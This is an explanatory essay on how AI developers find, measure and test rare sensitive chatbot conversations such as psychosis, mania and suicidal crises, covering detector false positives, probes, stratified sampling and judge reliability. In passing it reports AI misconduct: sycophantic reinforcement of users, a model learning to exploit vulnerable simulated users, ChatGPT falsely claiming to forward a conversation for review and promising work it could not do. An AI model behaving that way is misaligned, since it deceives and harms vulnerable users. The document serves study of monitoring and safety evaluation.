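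### What the evidence says about frequency

Some of the clearest early evidence is about factual recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many of a model's training documents mentioned both a trivia question's subject and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large public model of the time, was 25% accurate on questions with about ten such documents and over 55% accurate on those with about 10,000.

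People given the background text did best on the rarest questions, so those questions were probably not harder in themselves. The researchers also retrained a smaller model after deleting the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the number of documents affected accuracy. Systems that could look up a relevant document depended much less on their training data.

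A model can't work out a fact such as Dante's birthplace from general principles, but it may be able to work out how to behave, for example that someone who hears threatening voices needs help. General text also contains plenty of material about suicide and psychosis. Examples are scarce mainly in post-training, where the model learns what to do with that knowledge.

Studies find that models do worse on what is scarce in their post-training data, though not always by much. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) simulated a majority and a minority who wanted different things from film reviews, then cut the minority's share of the data from 20% to 1%. The minority's average score fell by 12% with an existing method, MaxMin-RLHF, and by less than 6% with a method that learns features common to both groups. But 1% is a hundred times larger than one in 10,000, and the minority differed in taste, not in the kind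 of help it needed.

A few well-chosen training examples can help a lot. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) deals with models that become less safe when developers train them further for another purpose. With no safety examples in the new data, the model had a harmfulness score of 2.37. Adding 150 random safety examples reduced it to 1.48, and adding 150 that covered the different categories of harm reduced it to 1.32. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.57 and 0.53 respectively, so when the examples covered the different categories, the first 150 reduced the score more than the next 850.

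*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that adding more safety data eventually stopped helping, and that a better mixture improved safety with less data. That mixture separated openly harmful requests from implicitly harmful ones. The distinction also matters in crises, because training on a thousand explicit statements of suicidal intent may do little to help a model recognize an indirect hint.

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Not Universal* that models protected some groups from hateful content much better than others. But training a small model on some groups also improved its protection of groups that the training left out.

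### Redwood Research's attempt to train out one failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make one kind of failure almost impossible. In an artificial task, a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one, which was not supposed to introduce an injury. The researchers left this model unchanged and trained a separate classifier to estimate the chance that a sentence introduced an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and tried again.

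The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of which contained injuries. The researchers then used *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training on them. They did this in three rounds. Contractors wrote snippets with injuries they hoped the classifier would miss, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attempts, and contractors then used a tool that suggested words to swap. These rounds added about 19,000 training snippets. To compare versions of the classifier fairly, the team removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time.

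The classifier became harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

The researchers measured no improvement on ordinary stories. They collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 (2.4%) contained injuries. The original classifier missed two of these, and the retrained versions missed two or three. Most of the reliability came from the strict threshold, which made the system reject about a quarter of harmless snippets but did not noticeably reduce story quality. With only two misses, the 95% range for the true miss rate is about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a test of this size could not have detected a halving of the miss rate.

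Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later called the tone of the original announcement too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated glaring mistakes. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher wrote a sentence in which a man dies instantly, and the classifier's estimated chance of an injury was 0.10%. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the lead researcher told the interviewer, Filan, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes.

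The team thought that most of the contractors' examples were too borderline to teach the classifier about obvious injuries. The team had also updated the classifier only once during the final round, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. The classifier may have learned to spot the style of the attacks without getting better at recognising injuries. It was also small, with 304 million parameters, and failed to learn even the adversarial examples it was given.

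A shortage of examples was not the main obstacle here, since injuries were about 240 times as common as a topic with a prevalence of one in 10,000, and the researchers added thousands of difficult cases. Current chatbots are far more capable and would rarely overlook a man's death, so the experiment is weak evidence about their failure rates. One lesson still applies to developers, who can't assume that a model trained only on borderline cases of suicidal language will handle the obvious ones.

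### Is scarcity really the cause?

The evidence that scarcity causes this weakness is the arithmetic above and the improvements that companies have reported after training on these conversations. But developers can add more of these conversations to the training data than ordinary traffic supplies. Clinicians wrote model replies for OpenAI, and the company could request more than ten. If a few hundred good examples make a large difference, scarcity better explains why a developer might overlook a problem than why the problem would persist once the developer knows about it.

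More preference data will not necessarily remove sycophancy, because the problem can lie in the training objective. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons in their analysis and find that training can still amplify agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because asking people which reply is better mixes up good replies with agreeable ones. This goes too far, since reward models favoured correction on most prompts in the test by Shapira and colleagues, and raters who know what to look for can supply a different signal.

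Sycophancy in common situations supports the same conclusion. A random set of 100,000 conversations would include around 700 in which users sought guidance about relationships, yet Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of such conversations.

Scarcity alone also can't explain why models do badly in rare situations, since the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out 2% of its simulated therapy users. In runs where all users rewarded harm, bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A small minority of users can evidently teach a model a lot if their feedback is consistent. The difficulty with real crises is that feedback may be missing or may consistently favour the wrong reply.

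A third explanation is that companies choose engagement over safety. Williams and colleagues note that user ratings cost companies nothing to collect, and that training on satisfaction or engagement serves their commercial interests. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because users liked it, despite staff concerns, which fits this explanation. Differences between companies also fit it. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested chatbots on messages from 12 datasets and found that several often responded to crises in line with best practice, while Grok 4, which it describes as having minimal safeguards, did poorly. Crises are rare for every general-purpose chatbot, so rarity alone can't explain the gap. But the gap could also come from a lack of effort or skill rather than a wish to increase engagement.

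The most optimistic view is that capable models don't need many examples, because they can reason from a written policy to cases they have never seen. *SHARD* (2026) describes a safety method that works partly this way. Given only the name of a new category of harm, the method generates guidelines from a general set, without any new labelled data. The newer chatbots in Transluce's test also reinforced delusions much less often than the older ones, though psychosis presumably had not become more common in the meantime. This improvement doesn't settle whether the optimistic view is right, because developers had also added training aimed at these conversations.

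A policy helps only if the model recognises that it applies. A chatbot with a good policy for responding to delusions may not apply it if it mistakes a delusional user for a novelist. The policy must also settle the question at hand, but clinicians who disagree about a quarter of replies would probably disagree about parts of the policy too.

Some experiments could separate these explanations:

| Experiment | Result that would point to scarcity | Result that would point elsewhere |
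|---|---|---|
| Train copies of one model with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary users' comparisons from the rare kind | Failures keep falling as comparisons are added | Failures level off or rise, which suggests that the ratings reward the wrong thing |
| Keep the number of comparisons fixed and replace ordinary raters with clinicians | Little change | A large improvement, which suggests a problem with the objective |
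| Test the same habit in a common setting, such as praise for a weak business plan | The model does well there and badly in the rare setting | It does badly in both |
| Put a detailed policy in the model's instructions without further training | Little change | Failures mostly disappear, so the model already had the ability |

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes a suitable way to test whether what a reward model learns in one domain transfers to others. The model is trained on comparisons from one domain, then tested on domains that supplied no training examples. Testing it on unused comparisons from the training domain can't show whether the learning transfers.

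None of these experiments would show whether a company had put engagement first. That would take internal records showing, for example, that managers rejected a safer version because people used it less.

The existing evidence closest to the business-plan test favours the training objective over a scarcity of examples as the explanation, since chatbots have flattered users in ordinary conversations. For delusions and emotional reliance, the most likely explanation is that models learn from common chats to agree with users and get too few corrections from rare ones to stop. Scarcity better explains why a model misses a veiled hint of suicide, because the model has to recognise a situation it has seldom seen.

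## Finding rare conversations in real traffic

A developer who needs more examples of conversations with manic or suicidal users can search for them in the chatbot's traffic. Nobody can read a billion messages a day, so software first has to flag the likely examples. When a kind of conversation is rare, most of the messages flagged will be false positives, even if the software is good.

### Why most flags are false

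A detector can miss relevant messages or flag irrelevant ones. Its *recall* is the share of relevant messages that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of irrelevant messages that it flags.

Suppose a detector for signs of psychosis or mania has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and that one message in 10,000 is relevant. A million messages include 100 relevant ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Its *precision*, the share of flagged messages that are relevant, is therefore 95/10,094, or 0.9%.

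If *p* is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With a small *p*, almost everything depends on *f*. Perfect recall would hardly improve the detector in the example, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would make about half of its flags correct:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags per million messages | False flags per million messages | Precision |
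|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

A false-positive rate of 0.01% is hard to reach because many harmless messages sound like a crisis. Novelists write manic characters, nurses ask about patients, and students joke that an exam makes them want to die.

Published scores often look much better than this because researchers test detectors on sets in which half the examples are relevant. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports a detector of unsafe conversations with a precision of 93.5%, a recall of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 5.5% on a test set of 364 conversations, half of them benign. If only one conversation in 10,000 were unsafe, only about one in 700 of the detector's flags would be correct. Even if it had flagged none of the 182 benign conversations in the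 test, the rule of three would only have put its false-positive rate below about 1.6%.

Detectors designed to review large volumes of chat logs also raise many false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that scores messages in 14 categories of harm. When allowed to flag up to 5% of safe items, it catches 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies, while the next best models catch about 66% of each. But if a service handled a billion safe messages a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 50 million false flags daily. Language models that reason about each message before giving a verdict did much worse under the 5% limit. Nearly all their scores were close to 0 or 1, which leaves a developer little room to accept more missed harm in exchange for fewer false alarms.

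The same detector can be useful on one service and nearly useless on another, because its precision depends on how common relevant messages are. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health support chatbot with a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm. When the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. If one message in 100 were relevant there (an invented figure), the detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 49%.

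Recall is harder to measure than precision. A developer can measure precision by grading a sample of flagged messages, but to measure recall they also have to find the messages the detector missed. The detector in the example misses five per million, or about one in 200,000 unflagged messages, so a developer would have to read around 600,000 unflagged messages for a 95% chance of finding one. Many developers will instead test recall on cases they already know about, which are probably easier to recognise.

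### How false positives distort prevalence estimates

A developer who counted flags in the example would conclude that 1.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, about 100 times the true rate. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the count would be almost double the true rate.

OpenAI says in a footnote to its October 2025 estimates that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares its detection system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The announcement does not include the system's recall or false-positive rate. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. If it did not correct for false positives, a false-positive rate of 0.005% would account for half of that figure.

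A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct the count:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose the measured prevalence is 0.0195%, the recall is 95%, and the true false-positive rate is 0.01%. If the developer knows the false-positive rate, the formula gives the correct prevalence, 0.01%. If they think the false-positive rate is 0.005%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.015%, and if they think it is 0.015%, the formula gives 0.005%. Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.01% to within a fifth of its value requires about 96 false positives, and a developer would have to check nearly a million ordinary messages to find that many.

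Social media companies have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that when the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of the measured violations false. Pinterest therefore focuses on reducing false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable. It also treats a sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect until it has labelled the same items again and experts have checked the ones that affect the estimate most.

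Estimates of how many *users* are affected can be even further off, because each user has many chances to trigger a false flag. Suppose the average user sends 30 messages a week and the detector wrongly flags one message in 10,000. About 0.3% of unaffected users would get at least one false flag a week, more than four times OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% for users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Requiring two flags would almost eliminate these errors if they were independent, but the same user may trigger them repeatedly, for example when a novelist is writing a manic character.

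### Cheap filters and stronger judges

Developers can reduce false alarms and costs by searching in two stages. A cheap filter checks every message, and a stronger judge reads only the flagged ones.

Suppose the filter is the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It passes 10,094 of every million messages to the judge. If the judge correctly flags 90% of the relevant ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 86 correct flags and 100 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.9% to 46%, while recall falls from 95% to about 86%. The judge reads only 1% of the traffic.

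This calculation overestimates precision if the judge makes the same mistakes as the filter. The harmless messages that reach the judge are the ones that most resemble a crisis, so it will probably accept a larger share of them than of ordinary messages. If it accepts 10% of them, precision falls to about 8%.

One kind of filter, a *probe*, is a small classifier that takes a language model's *activations* as input. Activations are the internal numbers the model already computes to produce a reply, so a probe needs little extra computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They defined high-stakes interactions broadly, as those where a model's output could have serious consequences, including investment and medical advice. They used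 training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six outside datasets that included medical notes and real conversations.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The probe used about a millionth as much compute as the language models it was compared with. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the developer would use the probe improved it considerably.

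*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites this work by McKenzie and colleagues as evidence that probes can "reliably detect high-stakes interactions". That claim is too strong for an alarm that misses more than half of the cases. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They recommend using probes as a first filter, with a higher false-positive rate. Their test was also easier than real traffic, because they removed ambiguous examples.

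The researchers also combined the two methods. They sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's, which worked better than either method alone for the same amount of compute. Choosing cases near the median makes sense in their datasets, where half the cases are high-stakes and the median therefore falls near the boundary. In real traffic, the median message might be an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, so a developer looking for one message in 10,000 would do better to send the highest-scoring messages to the language model.

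*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) gives three reasons companies have not adopted probes more widely. Probes catch too little at low false-positive rates, they are poor at locating the harmful part of a conversation, and running them on every word requires changes to the software that serves the model. To help probes locate the harmful part, the paper labels separate chunks of each conversation. The same approach could help a reviewer find where a delusion begins in a conversation of several hundred messages.

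*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor can rank harmful and harmless cases almost perfectly in tests without having identified the harmful content. It may have learned an accidental difference between the two groups, such as writing style. A probe can also become outdated when the developer updates the model, because the activations it reads change.

### Getting an unbiased rate from a biased sample

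A filter helps a developer collect rare conversations, but the collection can't show how common they are. If 5% of flagged messages are relevant, the share in all traffic is still largely unknown. *Stratified sampling* solves this by including some messages that the filter didn't flag.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the procedure for online comments. A classifier sorts the comments into bins by score, people label a random sample from each bin, and the researchers weight each bin's result by its share of all comments.

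Suppose there are 10 million messages, 1,000 of them relevant, and the developer can afford to label 20,000. A simple random sample would contain about two relevant messages. The developer instead puts the 1% with the highest scores in one bin and everything else in another:

| Bin | Messages | Relevant messages | Messages labelled | Relevant messages found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 100,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 90 |
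| Low scores | 9,900,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

In a typical sample, the estimated prevalence is

0.01 × 90/10,000 + 0.99 × 0/10,000 = 0.009%.

The true figure is 0.01%. About one time in ten, the low-score sample contains a relevant message. Because that message represents 990 messages in the full set, the estimate jumps to about 0.019%. The estimate is still *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many samples is correct.

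A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as people label the samples correctly. In this example, stratified sampling finds 45 times as many relevant messages as random sampling, but it only roughly halves the typical error in the estimated prevalence. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 relevant messages in the low-score bin. The estimate would be most precise if about three quarters of the labels went to that bin. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy"* says that bins with very low prevalence need few labels, but this one needs many because it contains 99% of the traffic.

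Pinterest uses a smoother version of the method. Dobi and colleagues give each item its own chance of selection, which rises with its risk score and its number of views. A small constant in the formula ensures that no item's chance is zero. For messages, which all count equally, the estimate would be

prevalence ≈ Σ(*yᵢ*/*pᵢ*) / Σ(1/*pᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is 1 if message *i* is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and *pᵢ* is the chance of picking that message in a single draw. If one message is fifty times as likely as another to enter the sample, it counts for a fiftieth as much.

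A language model labels Pinterest's samples using an expert-reviewed policy. This is about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review alone. Pinterest has made daily estimates this way for over a year. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to rely on complaints.

Weighting corrects for how the messages were chosen, but it doesn't correct labelling errors and can magnify them. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 0.1% of the low-score messages in the example as relevant. That is only ten mistakes, but each counts as 990 messages, so the estimated prevalence rises to about 0.11%, eleven times the true value. A person can check those ten messages in a few minutes.

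### LASER and repeated rounds of search

In late 2026, OpenAI introduced a search method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). OpenAI says it combines logistic classifiers and reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluations.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that summarises a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A *logistic classifier* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

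P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)).

Here the *x*s are the numbers in the embedding, and the classifier learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. Once the embeddings exist, scoring a message takes a tiny fraction of the computing power a reasoning model would use to process it.

A recursive search with these components could work as follows:

1. Staff collect a few dozen examples of the conversations they want, from earlier cases or from experts who write them.
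2. They train a logistic classifier to distinguish these from ordinary messages.
3. The classifier scores all the traffic, and a reasoning model reads and labels the few thousand messages with the highest scores.
4. Staff add the new labels to the training examples, including the false alarms, and repeat the last two steps.

As an invented example, suppose the reasoning model reads 2,000 messages in each of two rounds and finds 40 relevant ones in the first and 200 in the second. If one message in 10,000 is relevant, it would have to read about 2.4 million random messages to find that many, which is 600 times the 4,000 it read here. The false alarms also help train the classifier to distinguish a manic user from someone who is merely excited about a new job.

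The classifier may not need many examples to begin with. In *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill tested logistic regression on embeddings from small language models in 17 sentence classification tasks, and found that tens of labelled examples were enough to make the models strong classifiers. But their tasks had only two to four classes, and finding one message in 10,000 requires a far lower error rate.

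Repeated searching can keep finding the same kind of message. If the first examples are all explicit statements of suicidal intent, the top-scoring messages will mostly be explicit too, and each round will make the classifier better at finding explicit messages. The search may never find a user who gives away a pet and asks how to cancel a lease. The developer should therefore also send some low-scoring messages to the reasoning model in every round. If the developer picks them with known probabilities, the same labels can also be used to estimate prevalence.

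### Searching for failures nobody had listed

All these methods require the developer to know what to look for. OpenAI was not looking for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so a detector for known problems would not have helped. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find unexpected failures from users' reactions.

The researchers gave reasoning models past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed this use. Without a list of failures to check against, the models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assessed whether ChatGPT had caused it. They explained what had gone wrong and quoted evidence, then grouped the cases into common themes.

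Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models. In one case, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, suggesting increasingly aggressive tactics as the user grew more anxious. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro and lost all their data when ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows. Other users waited hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background but could not do.

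The method also detected known differences between models. It found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matched public complaints and OpenAI's release notes.

To compare judges, the researchers built a test from real traffic and from conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. Human experts had labelled how serious the problems were. GPT-5 judged severity more accurately than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and o3 did better than its predecessor o1. The ranking was the same on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the newer models improved mainly by finding more of the problems. Problems were more common in the test than in real traffic, so a judge's precision would be lower in actual use.

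Doubling the violation rate is a modest gain for a search compared with the stratified sampling example, where the high-score bin had 90 times the average prevalence. If mood worsened in 10% of conversations (an invented figure) and violations were twice as common in those as in the rest, a search limited to them would miss about 82% of violations. Sheahan gives no absolute rates, so the number of violations per million conversations is unclear.

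Looking for users who become frustrated or upset may miss some of the most dangerous conversations, because people can enjoy their delusions. A manic user whose plans the chatbot praises is likely to become happier, at least for a while. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to the Claude conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. A developer could also look for sudden elation, though most happy users have ordinary reasons to be happy.

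### What human reviewers can handle

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team at the company reviews possible threats to other people and can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

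A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. At a billion messages a day, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10 million flags a day and require 42,000 reviewers. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would reduce that to 195,000 flags and about 800 reviewers. A team of 50 could read only 6% of those flags. Two minutes is optimistic, because a reviewer may have to read a long conversation to tell a novelist from someone with a plan.

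Companies can shorten the queue for human review by including only the most serious cases, but reviewing those still takes time. Someone who describes a suicide plan at midnight may die before a reviewer starts work in the morning. Human review is better for catching dangers that develop over days and for providing the labels developers need to check their software.

An automatic response is faster, but the detector has to be more precise when a mistaken response would do more harm. If half the flags are wrong, a helpline number at the bottom of a reply does little harm to the users who didn't need it. Wrongly suspending an account is worse, and a visit from the police can be frightening or dangerous. In December 2026, OpenAI announced in-chat warnings and temporary account pauses for conversations that suggest a growing risk of violence. It developed them with Moonshot, a violence prevention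 organisation unrelated to the Chinese AI company of the same name.

Detecting these conversations also helps only if someone responds. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines the conversations of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced over nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him it was sending the conversation to OpenAI for review. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's protections for suicidal teenagers had not notified their parents.

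### The privacy objection

Some people would not confide in a chatbot if they expected a stranger to read their messages, so scanning could drive away some of the users it is meant to protect. Sarah, one person in the Pulitzer Center's article, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. False positives strengthen the privacy objection. When fewer than one flag in 100 is right, a company that reviews every flag reads the private messages of more than 99 people who are not in crisis for each one who is, assuming one flag per person.

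Altman has also warned that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over users' most sensitive stored chats, as Smith (2025) reports in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*. Altman called this "very screwed up".

While resisting a demand from The New York Times for users' conversations, OpenAI said it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems. It said that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, carefully vetted team of people. It also plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that nobody else, including OpenAI, can read them.

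With automated detection, people would need to read far fewer conversations, but encryption would make the detector harder to check. A probe or classifier could still run while the chatbot processes a message to answer it. Staff could not go back later to look for cases it had missed, or measure its false-positive rate on ordinary conversations, except in chats that users had agreed to share. Sheahan's study already had this limitation. It excluded everyone whose settings did not allow the use of their data, and people with something painful to hide may be more likely to choose those settings.

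Privacy also prevents outside researchers from checking the companies' figures. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) suggests substituting WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access in return for letting their chats be published, which probably discouraged confessions. The researchers used a random sample of about 100,000 conversations, two thirds of which had no more than two user messages. If one conversation in 10,000 involved a particular kind of crisis, the sample would contain about ten such conversations, and few would be long enough to show a delusion developing.

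## Building a test set for one rare kind of conversation

To turn a few hundred real conversations about delusions into a test, the developer has to decide which to use, what a good reply to each would be, and how to grade thousands of replies without asking a clinician to read every one.

### From a definition of harm to a graded reply

OpenAI described its procedure in October 2025. Staff define the harm, start measuring it, ask outside experts to review the definitions, change the model or the product, and measure again. They write the definitions in guides called *taxonomies*, which list the features of a sensitive conversation and describe good and bad responses.

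A conversation that fits no entry in the taxonomy won't become a test case. OpenAI's mental health taxonomy covers psychosis, mania and milder signs such as an isolated delusion, but the company puts the most acute depression under suicide and self-harm. Some entries are hard to write because experts don't know which replies help. Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts to define 14 behaviours for its test, and only half of those behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half includes helping with a story that may be about the user's own suicide.

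An invented example about emotional reliance shows how an entry can be used to grade a reply. The entry covers users who give up time with other people to talk to the chatbot. It excludes users who just enjoy the chatbot and novelists writing about characters who are attached to one. A reply is graded as good if it is warm and encourages the user to keep seeing people, and as bad if it presents the chatbot as a replacement for friends and family.

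In the test case, a user who has been chatting about films mentions that they told their sister not to visit this weekend, because talking to the chatbot is easier. An expert then writes a *rubric*, a list of specific things for the grader to look for:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Shows some understanding of why the visit feels hard | 2 |
| Encourages the user to stay in touch with the sister | 4 |
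| Suggests a manageable next step | 2 |
| Presents the chatbot as a replacement for the sister | −6 |
| Lectures or diagnoses the user | −3 |

The grader adds up the points for every criterion that the reply meets and divides by 8, the highest possible total. Three possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Breaks the policy? | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| "You don't need her when you have me." | Yes | −6/8 |
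| "I can't discuss personal matters. Please speak to a professional." | No | 0/8 |
| "Visits can be tiring. Could she come just for lunch, so you still see each other?" | No | 8/8 |

### Choosing the cases

Real conversations show how people actually write, including typos and sudden changes of subject, but privacy rules limit their use. Experts can write cases that a search of real conversations has missed, though the patients they invent may sound like textbook examples. Language models can easily produce variations, such as the same message written by a teenager or in Polish, but the variations tend to resemble each other. Developers often mix these sources. HealthBench, a public test of health conversations from OpenAI, combines synthetic conversations with material from people who were trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare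 with release of HealthBench*.

A large test can still provide little evidence about any one group. Suppose a developer wants to cover a taxonomy's ten situations across three age groups and five languages. That makes 150 combinations, so a test of 1,000 conversations has fewer than seven for each on average. The developer would need about 60 conversations per combination, or 9,000 in total, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time in a given combination.

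MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). That averages 64 per language, covering everyday problems, high-risk situations and emergencies. Even if a model handled all 64 well, its failure rate in that language could still be nearly 5%. Translating an English test only partly solves this problem, because people in different cultures describe distress differently and the right reply depends on where the user lives. For example, someone in Warsaw needs a different crisis number from the American 988.

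Developers then keep mostly the hard cases, because a conversation that every model handles well can't show whether a new model is better. OpenAI says it chose examples that were likely to produce bad replies. The error rate on the test depends on how strict this selection was. If a model mishandles 500 of 10,000 candidate conversations, it fails 5% of them. If the developer builds the test from those 500 and another 500 that the model handled well, the same model fails half the test.

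OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of GPT-5.5's replies to a set of challenging prompts broke the harassment policy. OpenAI also had the model answer a broad sample of real conversations, and estimated that 0.056% of those replies would potentially break the policy, a rate about 300 times lower. Most ordinary conversations give a model no occasion for harassment, and those that do are usually easier than the test prompts.

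Choosing cases by their difficulty can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 500 of the 10,000 candidates, but only 100 of these failures are shared. If the developer builds the test from the old model's 500 failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores 80%, although the two are equally safe. To avoid this, the developer can choose cases that several models mishandle, or select cases without using the models being compared. A second test with randomly chosen conversations of the same kind would reveal the problem.

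In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi argues that for most kinds of forbidden content, typical performance matters more than performance on adversarial prompts. That makes sense for hateful statements, which do limited harm if they are rare and a user had to work to get them, but less sense for crises, where the user in an unusually difficult conversation may be the one in the most danger.

### Checking the judge against clinicians

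A test of 1,000 conversations produces 1,000 new replies every time a developer changes the model, so an AI judge usually grades them. Clinicians grade a sample of the same replies to check the judge's grades. The sample should include replies the judge passed as well as ones it failed, because otherwise the clinicians won't see the bad replies it missed.

Clinicians also disagree with each other, and even the 71% to 77% agreement that OpenAI reported includes some that would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

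κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If clinicians approve half of all replies, two of them will agree 50% of the time even if they grade at random, and OpenAI's figures give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approve 80% of replies, chance agreement rises to 68%, and kappa falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't publish the approval rates needed to calculate kappa.

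This much disagreement makes a score hard to interpret. Suppose each clinician is independently wrong about 15% of replies, in line with the earlier estimate. If 97% of a model's replies were good, a single clinician would pass only about 83% of them all. A majority vote among three clinicians would reduce the error rate from 15% to about 6%. But voting doesn't help if the clinicians disagree about what good care is, because then there is no single right answer.

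Judge models make mistakes too, often in favour of the model they are judging. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four judge models with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The judges gave systematically higher scores than the experts. They were reliable in rating how informative a reply was and how much guidance it gave, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety.

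A judge that is good enough for a weak model may be useless for a strong one. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. If 20% of a model's replies are bad, the judge fails 17.6% of all replies, which is close to the true rate. If the model improves until only 1% of its replies are bad, the judge fails 2.8%, and about seven in ten of those are good replies.

OpenAI found a mistake of this kind in the GPT-5.5 results. The model's score on hateful content had dropped from 0.943 to 0.868, and staff traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text. The company's policy allows such translations. A similar mistake in a test on suicide might fail a model for helping a nurse translate a patient's note.

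### Keeping test cases out of training

If a developer trains a model on the test cases, the model can learn the expected replies without getting better at anything else. This can happen even when the cases are split at random into training and test sets. If eight of ten versions of a conversation about a sister go into training, the model will have practically seen the other two. A stricter method is to keep a whole situation out of training, for example by training on conversations where users withdraw from relatives and testing on ones where they withdraw from colleagues.

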